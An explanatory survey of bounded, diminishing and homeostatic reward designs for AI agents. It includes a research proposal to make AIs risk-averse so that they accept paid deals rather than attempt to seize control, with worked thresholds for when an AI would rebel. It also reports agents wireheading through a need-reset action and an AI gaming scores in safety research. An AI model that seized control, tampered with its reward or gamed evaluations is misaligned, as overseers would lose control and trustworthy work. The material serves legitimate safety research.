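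Risk aversion doesn't require diminishing returns. The assistant that Jarne Ornia and colleagues studied had a linear reward, and avoided risk because it would lose all later rewards if the user's patience ran out. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model to follow different levels of caution. It uses conditional value at risk, which scores a policy by its average result in the worst share of cases, such as the worst tenth. If every amount on offer doubles, this measure doubles too, so the agent's choices stay the same. An agent can therefore be very cautious by this measure without being any less acquisitive.

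### Prudence in the economists' sense

In 1990, the economist Miles Kimball gave a measure of prudence, which concerns how much an agent sets aside for a risk it can't avoid, known as precautionary saving. This differs from risk aversion, which concerns the agent's choice between gambles.

Suppose an agent has 100 units now, will receive 50 at the next step, and doesn't discount. It saves 25 so it can consume 75 at both steps. Now suppose the later income is either 0 or 100 with equal probability. An agent with a logarithmic reward saves 39 instead. An agent with the reward c − c²/400 still saves 25, although it is also risk-averse, since it values a sure 50 at 43.75 and an even chance of 100 or nothing at 37.5.

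The amount an agent saves depends on the average marginal utility at the next step. If it saves 25, it will have either 25 or 125 at that step. For the logarithmic agent, an extra unit is then worth 0.04 or 0.008, which averages 0.024, compared with 0.013 if it were sure to have 75, so the uncertainty makes saving more valuable. The other agent's marginal utility falls in a straight line, so the average of 0.875 and 0.375 is 0.625, the same as its marginal utility at 75.

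Prudence requires marginal utility to fall steeply at first and then more gently as consumption rises. If u(c) is the reward from consuming c, risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″. For u(c) = log c, these are 1/c and 2/c. For u(c) = c − c²/400, prudence is zero because marginal utility falls at a constant rate. A prudent agent consumes less now to hold a larger reserve, which in a safety setting could look more like hoarding than restraint.

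### Rewards with and without a ceiling

An agent whose reward is the natural logarithm of its wealth always wants more, because each doubling adds 0.69 to its reward, however rich it already is. Such an agent would accept a 90 per cent chance of losing half its wealth for a 10 per cent chance of multiplying it by a little more than 512. The gamble breaks even at 512 because that is nine doublings, and a halving is nine times as likely. If the prize is large enough, the agent will take almost any risk short of losing everything.

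A bounded reward has a ceiling. One example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $500 is worth 0.993, and no fortune can add more than another 0.007. A one-in-ten chance of owning everything is worth at most 0.1 to an agent that has nothing. This agent would still pick up a free dollar, but it has almost no reason to risk what it has for more.

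The reward has an upper limit but no lower limit. Going from $0 to $500 raises it by about 1, while going from $0 to a debt of $500 lowers it by about 147. An agent with this reward therefore cares far more about avoiding large losses than about making gains of any size.

### Concave-utility reinforcement learning

Despite its name, concave-utility reinforcement learning usually applies a concave function to how often the agent takes each action in each state, rather than to reward. In standard reinforcement learning, the expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe replacing this sum with the concave function. Designers use this approach to make an agent explore widely, for example, or imitate an expert.

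Suppose an agent can go to one of two rooms, and the designer wants it to visit both equally often. The best policy is to choose at random. No fixed reward can single out this policy. If one room gives more reward, the agent should always go there, and if both give the same, always going to one is as good as choosing at random. Çelikok and colleagues cite a proof that some problems of this kind have no equivalent fixed reward, and note that the usual Bellman equations fail.

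In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) instead recompute a temporary reward as the policy changes. When the agent is maximising entropy, a common measure of how evenly it spreads its visits, the temporary reward for a room falls as the agent visits it more often. If the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time, the temporary reward is about 2.2 higher for the right-hand room than for the left. The rewards are equal when it visits both rooms equally often.

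Frequencies are averages over many runs, so this kind of curve need not make the agent risk-averse. The square root of the average takings is the same for an agent that always gets 50 and one that gets 100 half the time and nothing otherwise. The square root also ranks policies in the same order as the average.

### A proposal for risk-averse AI

A recent safety proposal relies on a bounded curve. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. Developers would still aim for a helpful and honest system, with risk aversion as a failsafe in case the system ends up with goals they did not intend.

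Suppose an AI could try to seize control and thinks it has an even chance of succeeding. If its utility is linear in resources, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe. Suppose instead that its utility follows the bounded curve above with α = 0.01, and that it believes there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A successful rebellion has a utility of at most 1, so the attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth more than that if the promised payment exceeds about $394. If the AI were 90 per cent sure of being paid, it would cooperate for about $81.

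These are present values of a stream of payments, so the daily wage required also depends on how much the AI discounts the future. Forethought assumes a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, at which $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day. At 50 per cent a year, the wage would have to be about 54 cents. An AI that cares little about the future would cost more to hire by the day, though a single payment now would avoid this.

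Forethought recommends this curve because it has constant absolute risk aversion, which means the AI makes the same choice between two gambles however much it already owns. Adding W to an agent's wealth multiplies e^(−αw) by the same number, e^(−αW), for every option, so their ranking doesn't change. An agent with a square-root reward lacks this property. It prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100 when it has nothing, but takes the gamble when it already has $1,000.

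The running total therefore has no effect on the choice, and trainers don't need to know what the AI owns or expects to receive. They can calculate the right choice in any gamble and reward it. Forethought proposes offering AIs real gambles during training and letting them spend the winnings, subject to checks. It argues that accurate rewards are much easier to give for gambles than for complicated work such as writing a million lines of code.

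Returns can also diminish too quickly. An AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10, but by the formula it would prefer to steal once α exceeds about 0.07. α can be lowered much further than it can be raised. With α 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks the work of a very capable AI could justify.

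Forethought argues that such an AI would not necessarily lose interest in its work as it gets richer, because a utility curve describes choices between gambles and does not by itself determine effort. People work less for an extra dollar when they are rich because they dislike effort. Developers could try to train AIs without that dislike, so that they work equally hard at any level of wealth. But the curve would then not limit how much these AIs take when taking more carries no risk.

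*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) starts instead from preferences an AI already has. Some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and refusing to satisfy them can turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. Mallen's main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but does careless safety research because it is so keen to score well. If developers satisfied its desire for a high score, the AI might focus on the research itself. Mallen thinks preventing unintended motives is a better defence.

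### Objections to the proposal

The argument fails if an AI is more confident of seizing control than of being paid. Forethought accepts this, and hopes to use deals with weaker AIs to make later AIs safe. In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley, who wrote the proposal with William MacAskill, pointed out that a salary worth $800 gives the example AI a utility of 0.9997. It would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97 per cent. That threshold applies only if the AI is certain of its salary, and falls to about 95 per cent if the AI thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of losing it.

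Mallen objected that risk aversion might interfere with good motives and with work that is hard to check, such as safety research. If payment motivates the AI, developers get work only as good as they can measure. Thornley answered that developers could promise a bonus for later, when they can judge the work properly. He also noted that the AI would be cautious only with its own resources. Hedge funds structure pay to encourage traders who are cautious with their own money to take risks with the fund's. But a deferred bonus motivates the AI only if it believes that someone will be able to judge its work, and willing to pay, years later.

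Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that it might be better for AIs to take risks. The commenter's reasons were that a failed attempt to seize control would be much clearer evidence of danger than a confession in exchange for payment, and that cautious AIs might wait until they are stronger. Thornley replied that people would have to accept a real chance that the attempt succeeds. The commenter agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be preferable overall, but expected less benefit from deals, partly because developers might discard any model that accepts one.

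If a developer can secure an AI's loyalty with a small payment, an outsider could do the same. Forethought argues that an AI with this curve cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that its developer will pay it $394, and at most a 50 per cent chance that an outsider will pay it anything, the outsider can't outbid the developer, however much it offers. This defence depends on the developer being more trustworthy than the outsider.

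A deeper objection is that an AI may have many preferences, and only some of them may be bounded. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent with one satiable preference and one insatiable preference is insatiable overall. For example, suppose we add one trillionth of a unit of utility per dollar to the bounded curve. At $100, this adds 0.0000000001 units, far too little to notice in training. At $1,000 trillion, it adds 1,000 units, so the agent would prefer an even chance of winning that much to any modest salary.

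Forethought expects training on real resources to shape the AI's underlying goals, because an AI that wanted unlimited paperclips and understood what money can buy would not choose cautiously. This argument is reasonable for the choices the AI faces in training, but it doesn't rule out a preference that matters only at far higher stakes. Forethought also warns that the curve falls so steeply below zero that an AI applying it to human welfare might disobey instructions, or do something far worse, to avoid a small risk of catastrophe. It therefore advises against combining the curve with a goal of maximising welfare.

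A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that diminishing returns might also stop an AI that has finished a task from using up the world's resources to make sure it measured the result correctly. A ceiling on the reward for the task would not be enough. As long as checking doesn't reduce the AI's reward, each further check slightly raises the chance that the task is done, and so raises the expected reward. The AI would also need a reason to save resources.

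### Training language models to be risk-averse

An AI's caution matters as a failsafe only when the stakes are enormous, but developers can safely train the AI only on small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it a choice between a safe option and a risky one at astronomical stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time. After training, it did so about 70 per cent of the time when it had learned from worked answers, and 52 per cent when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

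Caution carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. The gambles were also hypothetical, so the answers may not predict real behaviour. In a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubted that current techniques could make the trait hold in a superintelligent system. The reply was that nobody can be sure, but the chances are good enough to justify trying.

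Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a more general approach. They wrote short descriptions of a cautious character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse", and gave each one to a copy of the model. They then trained the model, without the description, to respond to open-ended decisions as that copy would. They used four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the target was again the bounded curve with α = 0.01.

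The two Gemma models came to behave much like the copies that had the description, while the two Qwen models learned less of the character. But when the tests changed the question format, the best Qwen versions chose the target option 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the original format. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model learned to be cautious but was too cautious, turning down good gambles on every question near the point of indifference.

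Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires about other traits. The largest consistent side effect was a stronger preference for immediate reward over later reward, which appeared in all four models. A designer can change γ and σ independently in the formula for consumption, but training a language model for one can evidently shift the other. People often describe a reward as both safe and soon, and the models may have learned that association from text. But Dhoot and colleagues measured the shift against the original models, so part of it may come from the training method rather than from the cautious character.

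## Do agents trained on diminishing or satiable rewards take less?

Researchers have tested such rewards mainly in small simulated worlds, with mixed results. When food was plentiful, agents that got less reward the more they had recently taken left more for slower rivals. Rewards with a set point, where too much is as bad as too little, worked less well. Standard learning algorithms mostly failed to stay near the set point, and one failed to learn its task once the agent could reset its own needs.

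### Leaving apples for a slower agent

In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) consider agents with unequal abilities. For example, self-driving cars that decide and accelerate faster might keep overtaking others in heavy traffic until the slower ones can barely move. The researchers wanted stronger agents to leave some rewards for weaker agents while still earning more than them.

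An earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich rewards each agent with the sum of everyone's rewards. Every agent then has to know what all the others receive, which may be expensive to arrange. Diminishing reward shaping uses only the agent's own record:

training reward = actual reward × F(I)

I is the total reward the agent received over the last W steps, and the factor F falls as I rises. The agent's state includes I but not the individual rewards that make it up, so the Markov assumption holds only approximately.

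Sun and colleagues tried three factors, each with a setting τ (tau):

| Factor | What it multiplies the reward by |
|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−I/τ) |
| Step | 1 while I is at most τ, and 0 above it |
| Negative step | 1 while I is at most τ, and −1 above it |

With the exponential factor and τ = 2, four apples in quick succession are worth 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, a drop steep enough that the agent can earn more by pausing. Suppose W is 5 and the agent can take one apple per step. If it never stops, five recent apples always count against the next one, so each new apple earns only 0.08. If it takes three in a row and then waits five steps, it earns 1.97 every eight steps, or 0.25 per step. Its training reward is then three times as high, though it takes three apples every eight steps instead of eight.

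The step factor works more like a quota. With τ = 2, the agent earns nothing for an apple if it has taken more than two in the last five steps, so its best plan is to take one every second step. With the negative step, the agent loses 1 for each apple over the quota.

The paper's general formula for F appears to contain a mistake. It sets F equal to the agent's recent takings, so the reward would grow as the agent took more, whereas all three factors used in the experiments fall as it takes more.

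### Results in two games

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of Gathering, the apple game from the study of foresight and aggression. The board has 5 × 5 squares. Apples appear only on some of the central squares, and each returns five rounds after an agent takes it. The agents can only move or stand still, so they can't attack each other. With two players, the stronger makes two moves per round and the weaker makes one. With three players, the strongest makes three moves per round and the weakest makes one.

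In the other game, Hunter Prey, the agents chase a single prey, which reappears after each capture. Sun and colleagues set W to 5 in Gathering and 10 in Hunter Prey. Each agent learned separately with its own deep Q-network, and γ was 0.99 throughout. Agents could see one another's positions but not one another's rewards.

The measure of equality was entropy. If pᵢ is agent i's share of everything the agents collected, the entropy is

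−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For two agents, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, a 60/40 split 0.97 and an equal split 1. Entropy depends only on shares, so two agents that collect one apple each also score 1. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured the total the agents collected, using the actual rewards rather than the reduced ones used in training.

In both games, the weaker agent got more and the shares became more equal. Gathering with three players gave similar results. The total taken tended to fall because an apple returns only after someone picks it, so some of what the stronger agent leaves is wasted if the weaker one is too slow to use it.

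The results appear only in charts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Sun and colleagues write that raising τ generally makes the stronger agent less greedy, except with the exponential factor. This is puzzling for the step factor, where a higher τ is a larger quota and would be expected to make the agent greedier. In the example above, raising τ from 2 to 4 would let the agent take five apples in every six steps at full reward, and a τ of 5 would remove the limit. Sun and colleagues recommend the step factor because it worked over a wider range of τ.

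Sun and colleagues compared apples that return after 5 rounds with apples that return after 20, using a step factor with τ = 6. The method made the stronger agent less dominant when apples were abundant but made little difference when they were scarce. This is probably because the agent loses reward only after taking more than six apples in five rounds. If each square yields an apple every 20 rounds, even 24 apple squares on the 25-square board would supply only six apples per five rounds on average, so the reduction would almost never apply.

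Sun and colleagues consider this desirable because the stronger agent holds back only when it is "satisfied". But the weaker agent is most likely to go without when apples are scarce. A smaller quota might have protected the weaker agent and left the stronger one with less, but the scarcity test used only one value of τ.

The experiments also don't compare diminishing rewards with a lower γ, which should work quite differently in this game. An agent with a low γ has less reason to walk to a distant apple, but it still takes every apple within reach. The earlier finding that short-sighted agents were less aggressive in Gathering doesn't apply here, because it concerned attacks with the beam.

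### Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping usually means giving an agent extra rewards along the way so that it learns faster. These rewards can have side effects. For example, an agent that earns a bonus whenever it moves closer to the prey might step back and forth to collect it repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. In potential-based shaping, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which expresses how good it is to be there. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

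γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 1 divided by the distance to the prey, and γ is 0.99. Moving from four squares away to three gives a reward of 0.99/3 − 1/4 = 0.080, and moving back gives −0.086. After discounting, the round trip loses 0.005, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

Over a long run, the agent loses at each step the potential it gained at the step before, so only −Φ of the starting state remains, whatever the agent does. Every action value in a state s therefore shifts by the same −Φ(s), and the best action doesn't change.

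Diminishing reward shaping, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best, and it multiplies the reward instead of adding to it. In Hunter Prey, Sun and colleagues added a distance bonus to the reward and then multiplied the sum by F, which breaks the cancellation. If F is 0.22 just after several captures, an agent loses only 0.019 by moving from three squares away to four. Once F has recovered to 1, moving closer again earns the full 0.080. An agent could therefore gain reward by retreating and returning, although Sun and colleagues don't report that any agent did.

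### Rewards with a set point

Under most diminishing rewards, one more unit still adds some reward. But under a homeostatic reward, the agent gets reward for moving an internal quantity towards a set point, so a unit that takes the quantity past that point lowers the reward.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed a theory of this kind for animals, in which a primary reward is an outcome that meets a bodily need. Each quantity that the body regulates is one dimension of a space, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains, and the animal's drive D is the distance between its present state and the set point. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) writes the reward as the fall in drive,

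rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a constant that sets the scale.

Suppose an agent's energy level is 40, its set point is 50 and β is 1. Eating 10 units reduces the drive from 10 to 0 and gives a reward of 10. Eating another 10 raises the drive back to 10 and gives a reward of −10. If the body then uses up energy, food becomes rewarding again, so over time the agent eats about as much as it uses.

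Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking such rewards is equivalent to seeking a stable internal state. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, notes that discounting matters in their theory because it favours the shortest path back to the set point. In the example, with γ = 0.9, eating 10 units at once is worth 10, and eating 5 now and 5 at the next step is worth 9.5. Letting the level fall to 30 before eating 20 units is worth −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. At γ = 1, all three are worth 10, so the agent has no reason to avoid the detour.

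A set point limits how much an agent consumes but not how much it controls. An agent rewarded for keeping its energy level at 50 might still build up a large store of food in case supplies run out.

### Food, drink and gold on a grid

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposes homeostatic goals as a safety measure. If a goal has an upper limit, the agent has less to gain from extreme actions. Pihlakas suggests set points for naturally limited needs, such as food and water, and diminishing returns for open-ended goals, such as money. With several goals of either kind, the agent should balance them instead of pursuing only one.

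To test this, Pihlakas built eight main environments and a simpler ninth, on a grid where agents can move over 5 × 5 squares. The simplest environment rewards the agent for eating, without limit. Others penalise both hunger and overeating, add a need for drink, or add gold and silver coins that the agent should collect in balance. In one, food grows back slowly when little remains and not at all once it is gone. In another, two agents share a single food square, and each earns a cooperation score when the other eats.

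Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, each with three network designs: deep Q-networks, and PPO and A2C, which adjust a policy directly. The agents trained for about a million steps per trial, over 100 trials, and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps each. For comparison, Pihlakas tested a random agent and one that follows handwritten rules. The language model GPT-4o-mini had a single trial, with one episode to learn from and one test episode.

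The table shows average scores when the layout of the grid changed between episodes.

| Environment | Random moves | Trained agents, worst to best | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.9 | 0.5 to 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food with a set range | −90.8 | −92.4 to −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink with set ranges | −181.8 | −184.6 to −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
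| Food, drink and gold | −177.3 | −183.5 to −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.5 | −183.4 to −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
| Food that grows back | 9.0 | 0.2 to 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared food | −87.5 | −90.1 to −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The deep Q-networks learned almost perfectly to eat without limit. When the reward also penalised overeating, they did about as badly as an agent moving at random. A few handwritten rules earned a positive score, so the task itself was not too hard. A fixed layout helped only a little, and the best trained agent scored −72.9 on food with a set range.

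These scores combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show that the agents ate too much. In the environment with shared food, overeating carries no penalty, yet the trained agents scored between −90 and −82, so hunger alone can probably account for scores of about −90. The agents may have failed to learn when to eat, in which case their scores would be little evidence of whether they were acquisitive.

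An environment where food grows back gives better evidence of agents taking too much too soon. The random agent did best because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread over the map. Trained agents found the food quickly and collected less in total, evidently because, like the handwritten rules, they ate it before it could grow. But the reward in this environment was the amount of food, with no set point or diminishing returns, so the result concerns patience, as the fish owner's problem did.

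Pihlakas also warns that averages can hide rare failures. In experiments with deep Q-networks, some agents did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the remaining 5 per cent.

### Language models with two needs

In a follow-up, *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid to focus the tasks on how much language models take. At each step, the model received its current levels and latest reward as text and answered with one or two numbers. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times on each of four tasks, for 100 steps per run.

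Both models largely succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target while it changed at random. With two quantities, they often began well and then consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini was already 301 units above its target for the second quantity when it started to increase its consumption. From step 31 it took 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions. At step 99, it took 325 units and was 10,984 above the target, even though the reward had penalised the excess throughout.

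Another task tested diminishing returns. The model could collect up to ten units per step, split between two goals, and each goal's reward grew more slowly as its total rose. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first. In one run, it put all ten into the first goal from step 11 until the end, finishing with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. If the rewards were logarithms of the totals, another unit of the second would then have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first.

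A hint that the goals needed balancing improved performance significantly but did not prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini split its ten units 5–5, then 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and then repeated 0–10.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising one goal when they are uncertain, perhaps because developers trained them on rewards that simply add up different goals. Or they may copy the pattern of their own recent answers, even when the situation has changed. The evenly spaced numbers in these examples fit the copying explanation well. A model that merely continues a rising series can look as if it has an unlimited appetite, because a rising series has no limit, whereas a falling one has to stop at zero.

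Both models succeeded to the end in some runs. *BioBlue* gives examples of failures but doesn't report how common they were. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a LessWrong post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, is slightly more cautious about the task with two targets, saying that the models only sometimes neglected one. Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

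The tests measured whether a model follows a diminishing or homeostatic reward when it appears in the conversation. They didn't train the models on these rewards, and doing so could make the models behave better or worse.

### An agent that could reset its own needs

A homeostatic reward limits how much an agent can gain from meeting its needs. Metoyer tested whether this limit also protects against wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing its task.

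In the main task, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Reaching the goal earns between 0.1 and 1, and arriving sooner earns more. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows at every step, up to a maximum of 1, unless the agent relieves it. The drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent's extra reward at each step is the fall in D.

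In half the runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. The agents trained with PPO for 2 million steps at γ = 0.99.

| Task | Runs that solved it without the reset | Runs that solved it with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor, a similar task | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The failure is surprising because the agent had so little to gain from the reset. If we add up the falls in drive over T steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

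(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) = D₀ − Dₜ, with t = T

D can't be negative, so the total reward is at most D₀, or 0.75. The first reset earns all of it. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, D reaches 0.03 after 16 steps, and the agent loses 0.03 in reward. Another reset only recovers that loss. Discounting can't raise the total above 0.75 either, because each loss comes before the gain that offsets it.

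An agent that also reaches the goal earns much more. Metoyer calculated the discounted return for 200 layouts of DoorKey and found that each had a solution returning at least 1.46. The best solutions used the reset once or twice and still went to the goal. On the same layouts, the trained agents with the reset action kept their needs low but typically earned about 0.7, less than half of the available reward.

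Solving the task would have earned more reward than cheating, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better policy. This differs from a case where an agent cheats because cheating earns more reward.

The trained agents' choices were still close to random. They used the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for an agent that picks each of the seven actions equally often. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 per cent.

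Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, so its needs stay low and it probably collects nearly all of the 0.75 without learning anything. Most of what it can still learn from this reward is when to press the reset. It rarely reaches the goal, and PPO rescales its learning signal within each small batch of experience, so frequent small rewards from the reset may outweigh an occasional large one from the goal.

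The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had begun to learn the task. The other 70 seem to have found the goal by chance without learning from it.

Metoyer compares the result with an earlier experiment on curiosity, in which researchers gave an agent a noisy television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning. But rewards for curiosity have no cap, whereas the DoorKey agent could never earn more than 0.75 from its needs.

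### A price on the reset

In the version of DoorKey where needs grow by 1/160 per step, Metoyer tried to make the reset less attractive by subtracting a small amount from the reward each time the agent used it.

| Cost per use | Runs that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

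A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 was enough. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and an agent acting at random uses the reset on one step in seven, or about 14 times over that horizon. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, the total is 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is 1.4, so acting at random loses reward overall and the agent has to change its behaviour. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at this penalty.

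Without any reward for meeting needs, 11 of 20 agents solved the task. With the reward but no reset, all 20 did, so the reward helped as long as the agent couldn't tamper with it. Other tests by Metoyer suggest that the improvement came from rewarding the agent for finding the key and opening the door. Agents whose needs never grew back learned the task just as quickly.

A penalty works only if the designer knows about the loophole and can penalize its use. Diminishing reward shaping could have a similar loophole, because an agent that cleared its record of what it recently took would earn the full reward again. The method doesn't cap the total reward, so tampering with the record could be the best policy.

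*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint, and its experiments cover two toy worlds and one learning algorithm. Metoyer didn't vary how strongly the algorithm encourages random actions, which could matter a great deal because the failed policies were nearly random. Because of a software fault, the agents also got no reward for opening doors during their first training episodes. Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes selective reporting less likely. The calculations showing that solving the task yields more reward came after the experiments.

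### Repeating the same relief

Some agents without a reset action kept dropping the key and picking it up again instead of taking it to the door, since each pick-up relieved a need that had grown in the meantime. In DoorKey, more agents did this when needs grew faster: none of 20 when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end.

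The agents gained nothing from this behaviour, though an observer might call it acquisitive. While they relieved one need, the other two stayed near their maximum. When Metoyer tested agents trained with the fastest-growing needs, their average discounted return was −0.94, far less than they could have earned by solving the task.

Metoyer also lowered the discount factor from γ = 0.99 to 0.95, which cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to 20. A short-sighted agent gives less weight to relief from later pick-ups, so the prediction was that no more than 2 of 10 agents would repeat pick-ups at the lower setting. At both settings, 7 of 10 did. With only ten runs at each setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.
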